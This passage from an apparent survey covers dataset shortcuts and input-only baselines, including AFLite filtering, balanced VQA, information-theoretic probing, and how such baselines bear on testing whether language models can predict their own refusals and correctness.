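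RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 79.1% on the filtered test, and people scored 94.0%. RoBERTa scored 50.0%, which is chance, when it was given only the words next to the gap. But the 79.1% came from training on a set that included the questions AFLite had removed. RoBERTa did no better than chance when trained on the 9,248 filtered training questions alone, whereas it reached 74.7% when trained on about 10,000 questions from the larger set. It must have learned something from the removed questions that also worked on the ones that remained. Either AFLite had discarded a lot of useful material or the filtered test still contained some of the same shortcuts.

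In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied AFLite to SNLI using RoBERTa embeddings. They also trained models on a random subset the same size as the filtered set, to check that any drop in performance was not simply due to less training data.

| | All of SNLI | Random subset | Filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 550,000 | 92,000 | 92,000 |
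| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The smaller training set accounts for only about 4 of the 30 points that RoBERTa lost. The hypothesis-only score also fell a long way, to 48.5%. It is hard to tell how much of that score reflects cues, because the filtered set has many more neutral pairs than contradictions, so always guessing "neutral" would score above one third.

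The best evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts comes from HANS, a separate test whose pairs are designed to mislead systems that rely on word overlap and similar cues. RoBERTa scored 28.2% on one type of HANS pair after training on all of SNLI, and 46.3% after training on a filtered third of it. On another type, its score rose from 21.7% to 38.5%. Filtering made little difference on most other tests outside SNLI.

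### Balancing with pairs of pictures

Goyal and colleagues balanced the visual question dataset whose biases they had described. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 pictures similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new picture. In the resulting dataset, VQA v2, most questions appear twice, with similar pictures and different answers. A system that sees only the question gives the same answer both times, so it gets at least one wrong.

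A question-only system had an accuracy of 48.2% when trained and tested on the old dataset, and 43.0% when trained and tested on the new one. The accuracy of the best full system fell only slightly, from 60.4% to 59.1%, though the new dataset gave it about twice as much training data. The full system scored 54.2% when trained on the old data and tested on the new, so it had been relying partly on the old biases.

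The question-only score is still well above the 24.0% that a system would get by always answering "yes". One reason is that workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, for example when they needed a banana that wasn't yellow. Another is that for about 9% of questions, the new picture turned out to have the same answer as the old one. Even with perfect pairs, a question-only system could get half the items right by learning the more common answer to each question.

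Unlike filtering, this kind of balancing doesn't depend on what a particular classifier finds easy, but it requires researchers to know where the cue is. Pairing pictures doesn't remove cues in the pictures themselves.

WinoGrande's twins are balanced in the same way, but AFLite undid some of this by removing only one sentence from some pairs. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the questions left after filtering have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half. The 2022 paper also argues that many of the remaining sentences don't meet the criteria for the kind of question WinoGrande was meant to contain.

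### Harder tests and valid tests

AFLite's classifiers read embeddings of whole items, computed by a model that has already learned something about the task. An item may be predictable from such an embedding because it contains a shortcut or because the model knows how to solve it, and AFLite removes it either way. One SNLI pair that it removed has the premise "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" and the hypothesis "A man smiles." The hypothesis only leaves out detail, which can give away the label, but the pair is also a valid example of entailment. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard genuinely easy items. They point out that human accuracy fell far less than the models' did after filtering, though it still fell by 10 points.

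Filtering can also increase the share of mislabeled and ambiguous items in a test set. For example, AFLite kept a pair in which the premise describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium and the hypothesis is "A man giving a speech". The official label is neutral, but many readers would choose entailment. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered test items from SNLI and MultiNLI that had each been labeled by five people. They found that the stronger the model used for filtering, the less those people agreed about the remaining items. They could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. They suggest that a test with many such items should ask systems to predict the distribution of people's answers rather than a single majority label.

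The same study tested whether filtering a test set with a model puts that model at an unfair disadvantage. The researchers filtered four test sets with each of 18 models, then scored all 18 on the filtered sets. Stronger filters lowered every model's scores. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also changed with the filter. Almost every model dropped several places when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose.

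BERT was still the best system on HellaSwag despite having been the filter, which is some evidence on the other side. The drop in rank that Phang and colleagues found is more persuasive because it recurred across so many models. The changes in order they found are weaker evidence of unfairness because, as they note, models that all score close to chance will swap places because of small random differences. Filtering with several models might reduce both problems, but it would take more computation and would still favor items on which people disagree.

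Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting items that current models get wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. If a task requires ten skills and the filtering model has mastered six, filtering tends to remove the items that test those six. A new model could then score well by making different mistakes from the filtering model rather than fewer, because the test no longer contains the items it newly fails. They recommend better data collection and more careful labeling instead, though they see a place for occasional adversarial competitions alongside ordinary tests. Bowman also co-wrote the study by Phang and colleagues, so the two criticisms are not entirely independent.

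This objection seems right about tests made up only of filtered items. It is weaker when researchers report both the filtered and full scores, because the full set still covers the skills that filtering removes.

### How many cues should go

A filter needs some standard for what counts as a shortcut. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose the strictest one: in a test of language understanding, any single word that correlates with the label is suspect. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic one and so takes the context into account. A good test should therefore have

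p(label | word) = 1 / (number of labels)

for every word. To detect departures from this, they calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is one third in SNLI. Suppose 36% of a word's occurrences are in neutral items. If the word occurs 100 times, z is about 0.6, which could easily be chance. If it occurs 10,000 times, z is 5.7, which is significant even after correcting for the 28,000 words that they tested. Collecting more data in the same way therefore doesn't remove artifacts. It only makes slight biases easier to detect, and easier for models to learn.

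Gardner and colleagues found many such biases in SNLI, including in ordinary words such as "for" and "there". The biases also affected a model trained on SNLI. When given only a single word, the model assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability if the word was strongly linked to that label in the data than if it was not.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words leaves some shortcuts in place, and that balancing everything also removes useful information. Their example is a training set with two positive phrases, "very good" and "not bad", and two negative ones, "very bad" and "not good". Each word appears equally often with both labels, but a system can still memorize the word pairs and then misread "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding each phrase again with the opposite label,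 which would leave nothing to learn. They also think that some correlations are worth learning, such as the assumption that people are happy to receive gifts unless the text suggests otherwise.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, adds that correlation is a poor guide to which cues matter. A word can correlate with a label that would stay the same if the word changed, and a label can depend on a word it doesn't correlate with. He concludes that deciding which cues are harmful requires knowledge of the subject.

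### Where the filtered benchmarks stand

The filtered benchmarks did not stay hard for long. In 2019, Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from existing models that matching people on HellaSwag would take a billion hours on a graphics card unless algorithms or hardware improved. Schwartz and Stanovsky report that by 2021 one model had reached 93% on HellaSwag and another had reached 90% on WinoGrande, so the best systems had largely solved both tests. Researchers have kept using WinoGrande to compare new models, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), which lists scores from 66.6% for Pythia 12B to 87.5% for GPT-4.

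Filtering did not permanently remove the shortcuts, because a filter only removes cues that its own classifier can find. BERT did poorly on HellaSwag's filtered questions even when given the context, yet Chandak and colleagues' small model later answered most of them from the endings alone.

### Labels that depend on the model

Researchers could filter or balance a self-knowledge test in the same way, by removing the prompts on which an input-only baseline succeeds. Gardner and colleagues' strict standard suits these tests better than tests of language, because an outsider can predict the label from any cue in the prompt, even a sensible one. But an SNLI pair has the same correct label for every system, whereas the labels in a self-knowledge test, such as whether a model will refuse a request or get a question right, depend on the model.

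A filtered set has to be rebuilt for each model. If one model answers questions about lock-picking and another refuses them, the same prompts have opposite labels, and a classifier trained on the first model's behavior is little help in identifying which prompts are predictable for the second. Further training or a new system prompt can change the labels too. Two models tested on their own filtered sets have answered different questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

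AFLite normally takes its embeddings from a capable model's hidden states. If that model is the one under test, the filter might remove exactly the prompts for which the model has clear private information about what it will do. The filter should therefore use only features that an outsider could compute from the prompt.

A more serious problem is that filtering can select for noise in the model's behavior, much as AFLite selected items on which people disagreed. Suppose a model treats 900 of 1,000 requests consistently and refuses each of the other 100 at random half the time. Researchers record one response to each request. An input-only classifier correctly predicts 95% of the consistent cases and half of the random ones, so it misses 45 consistent cases and 50 random ones. If the researchers keep only the 95 requests it missed, random cases make up 53% of the test instead of 10%. A model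 with perfect knowledge of its own tendencies would score 95% on the full set but only about 74% on the filtered one. The researchers might wrongly conclude that shortcuts had inflated the first score.

Running each request several times would reveal most of the random cases. The researchers could then drop them or ask the model to predict how often it will refuse. The second option is equivalent to Phang and colleagues' suggestion about human labels.

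Balancing has the same weakness. The counterpart of VQA v2's paired pictures would be pairs of requests with nearly the same wording, where the model refuses one and answers the other. Such pairs would be hard for a classifier that relies on wording. But they are most likely to occur near the boundary of what the model refuses, where its behavior may be least consistent, so each pair would need repeated runs to confirm that the difference is real.

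## What the success or failure of an input-only classifier proves

Studies of partial-input baselines have shown that a test can still contain shortcuts when an input-only classifier fails, and that the model doesn't necessarily use the same shortcuts as a classifier that succeeds.

### When the classifier fails

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built two artificial versions of SNLI that no hypothesis-only classifier can solve, although both are trivially easy for a system that also reads the premise. For the first, they made three copies of every item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with that label. For example, one item has the premise "Entailment" and the hypothesis "Animals are outdoors". Every hypothesis appears once with each label, so a classifier that reads only hypotheses can't beat chance. A system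 that also reads the premise can get every item right by copying the label from it, which requires no language understanding.

A premise-only classifier would expose this trick, so the second version splits the cue between the two sentences. Each premise contains one of three code words (A, C or E) and each hypothesis contains one of three others (B, D or F). Only the combination gives the label:

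| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

An input-only baseline receives the whole prompt, including both code words, but it could still miss the pattern. A word counter adds up separate evidence from each word, and here each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so the counter would learn nothing from them. A small neural network could easily learn the nine combinations. A baseline's failure is therefore evidence only about one kind of classifier trained on one set of data.

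Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI. A classifier based on BERT scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it was also given the last noun of the premise. Adding the noun corrected 15% of the hypothesis-only version's errors. In one of these items, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." The classifier predicted entailment from the hypothesis alone but correctly predicted contradiction once "camera" was added, apparently because similar training items paired cameras with smiling children. The researchers consider the extra noun useless to a human reader. That seems slightly too strong, since people tend to smile for cameras, but the classifier was still guessing at something the premise states.

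### When the classifier succeeds

A successful baseline shows that a system could have used a shortcut. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a model actually used one. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI, and it scored 91% with complete premise-hypothesis pairs and 70% with hypotheses only. They then selected items that a simple classifier or the hypothesis-only model had labeled correctly, and rewrote the premises by hand so that the right label changed.

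One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, the girl was walking an ox through a green field, so the label was contradiction. The new premise had the ox carrying her through the Sahara, which changed the label to entailment. A system that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the same answer for both premises.

RoBERTa, trained on complete pairs, got 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right on average. It got about 75% right on another 300 items from a related task, in which a system judges whether a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely. A word-based classifier that saw the complete edited items scored 16% and 24% on the two sets. RoBERTa was clearly using the premise, though it was right on 90% of the items that changed from contradiction to entailment and only 42% of those that changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger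 conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a system might be ignoring the context, but doesn't prove that it is.

The title of their paper goes further than this, and a larger study gave more mixed results. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced each premise with one from a random other item and counted how often a model changed its answer. A random premise should make a pair neutral, so they used only pairs the model had not already labeled neutral. On RTE, a small inference dataset, models changed their answers at least 97% of the time. On MultiNLI, the figure ranged from 47% to 82%, so some models often kept an answer that no longer had any basis in the premise.

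The partial-input baseline's performance was a poor predictor of how often models changed their answers. Models nearly always changed them on SQuAD 2.0, a version of the reading test that includes unanswerable questions, even though partial-input systems did well on it. Ordinary accuracy was no better a predictor. When the researchers added mismatched pairs to T5-large's training data, the model went from changing 71.5% of its answers on MultiNLI to changing 99.7%, while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

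*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies a similar test to AI judges that look for the error in a record of another system's work. It moves one cue within the record and leaves the error where it was, so only the cue's position can explain a change in the verdict.

Researchers could edit the prompts in a self-knowledge test in the same way. If a model refuses to write malware but will explain the history of malware, it should predict different responses to the two requests, even though both contain the word "malware". A model that passes isn't simply following that word. But an outsider might also pass, and that matters more for claims of privileged access than how the model reached its answer. A successful baseline has already shown that an outsider can match the model on the prompts tested, though the model may still have private information that would help on other prompts.

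### Why the prompt determines every hidden state

Calling a hidden state private raises a more basic difficulty. A language model with fixed weights and no random sampling always computes the same hidden state from the same prompt (apart from small rounding differences between runs). In symbols, the hidden state h is a function of the prompt x:

h = f(x)

Suppose researchers compute a label Y from the hidden state, for example whether the 300th number at layer 20 is positive. Anyone with the weights can find Y by running the model on the same prompt, even though Y may seem to be available only to the model.

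Information theory makes this precise. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about a label, measured in bits. A label with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional mutual information between Y and h given x is the amount by which learning h reduces the uncertainty of someone who already knows x:

I(Y; h | x) = H(Y | x) − H(Y | x, h)

An observer who knows f and has unlimited computing power can compute the label from the prompt alone. Both terms on the right are therefore zero, and so is their difference. This holds for every label that can be computed from the hidden state.

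*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) used this argument against a common way of interpreting probes trained to find grammatical information in models such as BERT. Processing a sentence can't add information to it, a result known as the data-processing inequality. If different sentences also produce different hidden states, no information is lost, so the hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but nothing about the model.

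The same argument applies to the definition of privileged access. Singh and colleagues require that a test's labels reflect something in the hidden states that is "not recoverable from the input alone". If this condition is taken literally, no label computed from an undisturbed, deterministic model could meet it. The condition makes sense only for a stated class of predictor, such as linear classifiers on layer-0 embeddings, trained on a stated amount of data.

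The amount of data matters because an outsider without the weights has to learn the relationship from examples. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) accounts for limited data in its measure of information, and the data-processing inequality no longer holds for that measure. Aoki and colleagues instead limit what the observer knows. They say a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if its internal states encode the quantity and an observer who knows only the input and output texts can't reliably recover it. This definition rules out running a copy of the model but doesn't specify how many earlier examples the observer may study. An observer with a million examples might succeed where one with a hundred fails.

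### Sampling and direct intervention

A baseline for reports about sampled text should take the reply so far as input, along with the prompt. A model that samples its words partly at random can reply differently to the same prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't determine the hidden states it computes while writing. But the randomness affects those states only through the chosen words, so the prompt and the reply so far together determine them. If a user asks a model to think of a number without writing it down, its hidden states contain no secret random number, because anyone who reran the model on the same text would get the same states.

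Sampling can also make the label random. If the label is whether the model refuses in a separate run, chance may partly determine the outcome, and neither the model nor an observer could predict that part.

Direct intervention on the activations has a much larger effect. Suppose a researcher flips a coin before each trial and, on heads, adds a vector v to the hidden state:

h′ = f(x) + v

The prompt is the same for heads and tails, so it contains no information about the coin. The altered hidden state may reveal the result completely, and I(Y; h′ | x) is then 1 bit. This is why Singh and colleagues say tests of this kind satisfy the privileged-access condition by design. An input-only baseline has to perform at chance here, so its failure is no evidence that the model noticed anything. Once the model starts to write, the added vector may also influence its wording, and an observer who reads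 the reply could then do better than chance.

### Information that a limited observer can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) proposes a measure of information that doesn't assume the observer has unlimited computing power. Its example is an encrypted message about an opponent's plans, which is almost worthless to anyone who can't break the code. In the standard theory, the encrypted message contains as much information about the plans as the decrypted version, because unlimited computation could break the code.

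To measure usable information, one first chooses a set of allowed predictors, V, such as all word-counting classifiers. Given an input, each predictor assigns a probability to every possible label. Its loss on an item is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. A predictor that gives the correct label 50% loses 1 bit. One that gives it 80% loses only 0.32 bits, and one that gives it 20% loses 2.32. The remaining uncertainty, H_V(Y | X), is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve from the input X. The usable information is the reduction in loss compared with the best predictor in V that sees no input:

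I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V includes every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, processing can increase usable information, as decrypting the message does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use.

A hidden state can therefore contain usable information that a word counter could not get from the prompt, even though the prompt determines the hidden state. But this is poor evidence of self-knowledge, because the model has already processed the prompt extensively. It may have inferred, for instance, that a question concerns an obscure treaty and so is probably hard, which another capable model could also infer. A claim of privileged access requires that V include predictors that can interpret the prompt about as well as the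 tested model does.

Xu and colleagues prove a limit on how far an estimate from a sample can be from the true value, and the limit is looser when V is a larger, more flexible set of predictors. The limit typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data.

### Information beyond a baseline

The simplest way to use a baseline is to subtract its score from the model's. In the refusal example at the start, the model predicted 900 of its 1,000 responses correctly and the word counter predicted 880. The model could have been right on every request the word counter got right, plus 20 more. Or it could have been right on 110 requests that the word counter missed and wrong on 90 that the word counter got right. In the second case, the two are using quite different information, and combining their predictions might give better results than using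 either alone. *Auditing Failure Attribution* reports such gains and losses separately because the difference between two accuracies doesn't show them.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this problem by giving the baseline's information to both predictors. They train one predictor on the baseline B alone and another on B together with the representation R that they want to study. They then subtract one loss from the other:

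I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

Conditional probing measures only the usable information that a representation R adds to a baseline B, so R's score doesn't fall when R lacks information that B already provides. Hewitt and colleagues used this method to study parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model with two layers that process context. With simple subtraction, the first layer had 0.20 bits more usable information than the word embeddings, and the second had 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between the layers came from losing information that was already available from the word itself.

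The same method works for self-reports. Suppose a model refuses exactly half of a set of requests, so the label has 1 bit of uncertainty. Researchers train three predictors and measure their average loss on new requests:

| What the predictor sees | Average loss | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 bits | 0.00 bits |
| The prompt | 0.60 bits | 0.40 bits |
| The self-report | 0.65 bits | 0.35 bits |
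| The prompt and the self-report | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |

Adding the self-report to the prompt reduces the loss from 0.60 to 0.50 bits. The self-report therefore contributes 0.10 bits that this kind of predictor did not get from the prompt, or one sixth of the uncertainty that remained with the prompt alone. The other 0.25 bits in the self-report duplicate what the prompt provided. Subtracting the prompt's contribution from the self-report's would miss the added information, because the self-report is slightly less useful on its own and the difference is −0.05 bits.

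A better predictor might get those 0.10 bits from the prompt alone, and the gain would disappear. An unlimited predictor would certainly get them if the model answered without sampling, because the prompt would then determine the self-report too.

The gain could also be an error in the estimate. Pimentel and colleagues compared how much information BERT's hidden states and simple word vectors carry about parts of speech in 11 languages. In theory, the hidden states can't contain less information than the words. But the estimated gain was negative in six languages, including −0.13 bits for Turkish. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training good probes on limited data. If training problems can produce an impossible result of that size, a gain of 0.10 bits needs careful checking.

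### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task from its training examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can do this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict these labels from hidden states. Because the labels are random, the probe can only recognize each word and memorize its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

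A linear probe for parts of speech in ELMo scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's high score on the real task is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo's hidden states represent grammar in an accessible form.

Pimentel and colleagues disagree with this approach. They think learning a task from a representation is the same as finding the information in it, so researchers should always use the most accurate probe. They also see no reason to penalize memorization, since people memorize a great deal when they learn a language.

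For input-only baselines, the advice to use the best available predictor seems right. The aim is to find out how much the prompt explains, and a weak baseline makes the model look better than it should. Memorization is a problem only if the test includes prompts from the baseline's training data, or near copies of them. Probes on hidden states are different. Researchers who claim that a hidden state contains something the model could easily use need to know how much of the probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learned, and selectivity helps with that.

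### What an outsider could do as cheaply

None of these tools determines which predictors an outsider should be allowed to use. Song and colleagues decide this using the limit on computation mentioned earlier. The model's method must be more reliable than any method that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model would qualify if it could infer its sampling temperature from its internal configuration while an outsider needed a probe that took more computation.

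They were responding to Comșa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which proposed the "lightweight" definition. Under this definition, a report counts as introspection if it is accurate and causally linked to the internal state it describes. Comșa and Shanahan left out privileged access because philosophers dispute whether even human introspection involves it.

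Comșa and Shanahan illustrated their definition with Google's Gemini models. When asked to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, Gemini said it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it could not have done. They rejected this as an imitation of human writers. They then asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "low". At a high one, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". They accepted this as minimal introspection because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the answer. They did not measure how often such answers were right.

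Song and colleagues measured this by having four GPT and Gemini models write sentences in a factual, "crazy" or unspecified style about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They ran each combination three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The requested style largely determined the answers, as described earlier. The subject had a smaller effect, with three of the four models answering "high" more often for the imaginary creatures than for elephants.

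The second part of the study used only sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below, or 1.5 or above. Song and colleagues asked a model to judge a sentence right after writing it. They compared this judgment with the same model's judgment when the prompt and sentence were presented as coming from an unnamed model, and with a different model's judgment of the same prompt and sentence. No method beat chance, and self-judgment gave no advantage.

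Temperature only affects the choice of words after the last layer, so a model's hidden states can reflect it only through words that anyone can read. The model could still have interpreted those words better than an outsider, because it computes a probability for each possible next word, and a sentence full of words to which it gave low probabilities suggests a high temperature. An outsider without the weights would have to estimate those probabilities. The experiment found no sign that models used this advantage. But since models and outsiders all performed at chance, the result is little evidence of whether models would beat outsiders on a question that models can answer.

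The definition based on the amount of computation required also has an awkward consequence. Song and colleagues allow the third party to prompt the model, so an outsider can find out whether a model will refuse a request by submitting it, which takes about as much computation as asking the model for a prediction. On a strict reading, a model's predictions of its own refusals could never count as introspection, even if it made them by working out its reply internally. Singh and colleagues accept such self-simulation as privileged access. Song and colleagues may not intend the strict reading, because they cite as evidence of privileged access an experiment in which fine-tuned models predicted their own behavior.

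Their definition doesn't specify whether an outsider's compute includes training a classifier, which may take a lot of compute to train but very little to run. It also compares the model with every possible process that uses the same amount of compute or less. One successful outsider is therefore enough to refute a claim of introspection, but failed baselines can't prove the claim, however many there are, because someone may still find a better one.

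A model could even stop counting as introspective, without changing at all, because someone invented a classifier that needs less compute. This makes more sense if the term is used to decide when a self-report is worth having, as Song and colleagues intend, but it would be strange if introspection were purely a fact about how the model works.

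## Predicting whether the model will answer correctly

Some questions are hard for almost every model, so someone who knows nothing about a particular model can still guess fairly well which questions it will get wrong. Any test of whether a model knows what it knows has to account for this.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They sampled 30 of the model's answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They added a small output layer to the model to produce the probability, then trained the whole model on these labels.

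Their largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new questions from the same trivia collection, TriviaQA. The skill carried over to arithmetic (0.928) but much less well to writing Python functions (0.687) or completing stories (0.606). When the model was also trained on those tasks, the last two scores rose to 0.881 and 0.853. So at least part of what it had learned from trivia was probably specific to trivia questions, rather than a general sense of what it knew.

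The estimates also changed sensibly with context. The model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% once the prompt included an article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. But anyone reading that prompt would also have raised their estimate of the model's chances.

Kadavath and colleagues noted that a model might be learning how hard a question is in general, and ran two tests on a pair of models, A and B, with the same design but different training text. The first test used questions that only one of the two got right. On the 650 that only A got right, A's average estimate was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, A's was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model gave the higher estimate on the questions it got right, which a shared sense of difficulty could not explain. However, each model had trained on its own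 record of right and wrong answers. It could have learned from that record that it was, say, good at sport, and an outsider with the same record could learn this too.

The second test dealt with this by training both models on A's record and, separately, on B's. They predicted A's results equally well, with AUROCs of 0.8633 for A and 0.8631 for B. On B's results, B scored 0.8717 and A scored 0.8460. Only B therefore had an advantage in predicting itself, of less than three points.

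### Questions that no model can answer

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced another early test, one that involved no training. Its dataset, SelfAware, contains 1,032 "unanswerable" and 2,337 "answerable" questions. The unanswerable ones came from websites such as Quora, and three annotators had to agree that each had no definite answer. Examples include "Are we alone in the universe" and a question about the fastest form of transport in 2050. The researchers chose the answerable questions from existing datasets, picking those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. A model does well if it expresses uncertainty only about the unanswerable questions.

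The labels are the same for every model, so they can't depend on what any one model knows. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, by Seo, Lee and Yeo, points out that a question about whether you like going to the mountains counts as unanswerable no matter how much the model knows about mountains. Sorting such questions requires reading comprehension, which an input-only baseline could also have.

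Yin and colleagues assumed that models could answer the other questions because the answers were on Wikipedia. But GPT-4 got only 42.64% of them right, and an early model, text-ada-001, got 2.48%. If GPT-4 had perfect self-knowledge and expressed uncertainty about exactly the questions it could not answer, it would flag all 1,032 unanswerable questions and about 1,340 of those labelled answerable. Its F1 score, which balances missed questions against false alarms, would then be about 61%, lower than the 75.47% it actually scored.

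### A baseline that reads only the question

Labels based on a model's actual answers avoid this problem, but questions can still give them away. Seo and colleagues measured how much with what they call the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE, which is an input-only baseline:

1. LLaMA-3-8B answers each question, and the researchers mark the answer right or wrong.
2. They train a small neural network to predict the mark from LLaMA's hidden state just before it starts to answer. This is the probe.
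3. They train a second network of the same design on a vector from sBERT, which turns the question into a summary of its meaning. The second network's score is the AQE.
4. They subtract the AQE from the probe's score and treat the remainder as LLaMA's awareness of itself.

sBERT has 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times fewer than LLaMA. Seo and colleagues chose it because it can recognize a question's topic and form but should know too few facts to tell whether LLaMA knows a particular one. They multiply AUROC by 100, so chance is 50. On six datasets, the baseline scored between 66.67 and 82.61.

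They describe three main shortcuts that could explain this. One is the domain of the question, since a model may be good at science and poor at history. Another is the question type. On the Mintaka dataset, LLaMA got 73% of yes/no questions right but only 40% of those that asked for a number. The third is an incomplete answer key. ParaRel, a collection of simple factual questions, asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. Because of gaps like this in the key, answers to "field of work" questions usually get marked wrong, and a classifier can learn that pattern.

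ParaRel had the strongest shortcuts. The probe scored 88.76 and the baseline 82.61, a gap of 6.15 points. The baseline achieved 84% of the probe's gain over chance without any information from inside LLaMA. The researchers then trained both networks on 15 of ParaRel's domains and tested them on the other 16, so that learning which domains LLaMA was good at no longer helped. The probe fell to 70.34 and the baseline to 57.55, widening the gap to 12.79 points.

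Seo and colleagues conclude that high scores in earlier work came largely from shortcuts, and the probe's drop of 18 points supports this. They also interpret the larger remainder as a sign that the probe used more information about the model once the shortcuts were gone. This second conclusion depends on how AUROC scores combine.

### Why the scores do not add up

The remainder measures self-awareness only if the contributions of the question and the model add up to the probe's score. Seo and colleagues assume that they roughly do. Their own results can be used to check this, because they also tried predicting correctness from LLaMA's confidence, the probabilities it gave to its leading candidates for the first word of the answer. They regard this as mostly information about the model, because such a simple measure can contain little information about the question.

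On ParaRel, confidence alone scored 71.03 and the question alone scored 82.61, where chance is 50. Their gains over chance can't simply add up, because a predictor with both would then score 103.64, above the maximum of 100. A probe given both the hidden state and the confidence scores got 88.78.

Overlap could explain part of the difference, since a model is probably more confident on topics that it answers well. But AUROC scores don't add even when the signals are independent. If each signal follows a bell curve for right answers and another of the same width for wrong ones, combining two independent signals that score 82.61 and 71.03 would give about 86.2, so the second would add only 3.6 points. Adding the same second signal to a baseline of 57.55 would give about 72.1, a gain of 14.5 points. The remainder on ParaRel could therefore double without any change in how much the hidden states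 reveal about LLaMA. Conditional probing would avoid this problem because it measures how much a predictor's loss drops when the predictor receives the hidden state as well as the question.

Some of the remainders in the paper are also wrong. For the HotpotQA dataset, one table gives a baseline of 70.14 and another gives 68.37, which is the figure for a different dataset. The paper subtracts 68.37 and reports a remainder of 12.21 points instead of 10.44. For Mintaka, it reports 8.54 points, but the scores it gives, 77.09 and 66.67, differ by 10.42. For a larger LLaMA model on ParaRel, it reports 2.90 instead of 3.90. The accuracy figures for LLaMA-3-8B on HotpotQA also conflict, with one table showing at least 68% for each question type and the main results showing 33% overall.

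The table below gives the remainders for LLaMA-3-8B, recalculated from the separate scores. "Explain" is a set of requests for longer explanations of people, places and other subjects.

| Dataset | Questions tested | Baseline | Probe | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | original | 82.61 | 88.76 | 6.15 |
| ParaRel | new domains | 57.55 | 70.34 | 12.79 |
| HotpotQA | original | 70.14 | 80.58 | 10.44 |
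| HotpotQA | no comparison questions | 55.37 | 73.17 | 17.80 |
| Mintaka | original | 66.67 | 77.09 | 10.42 |
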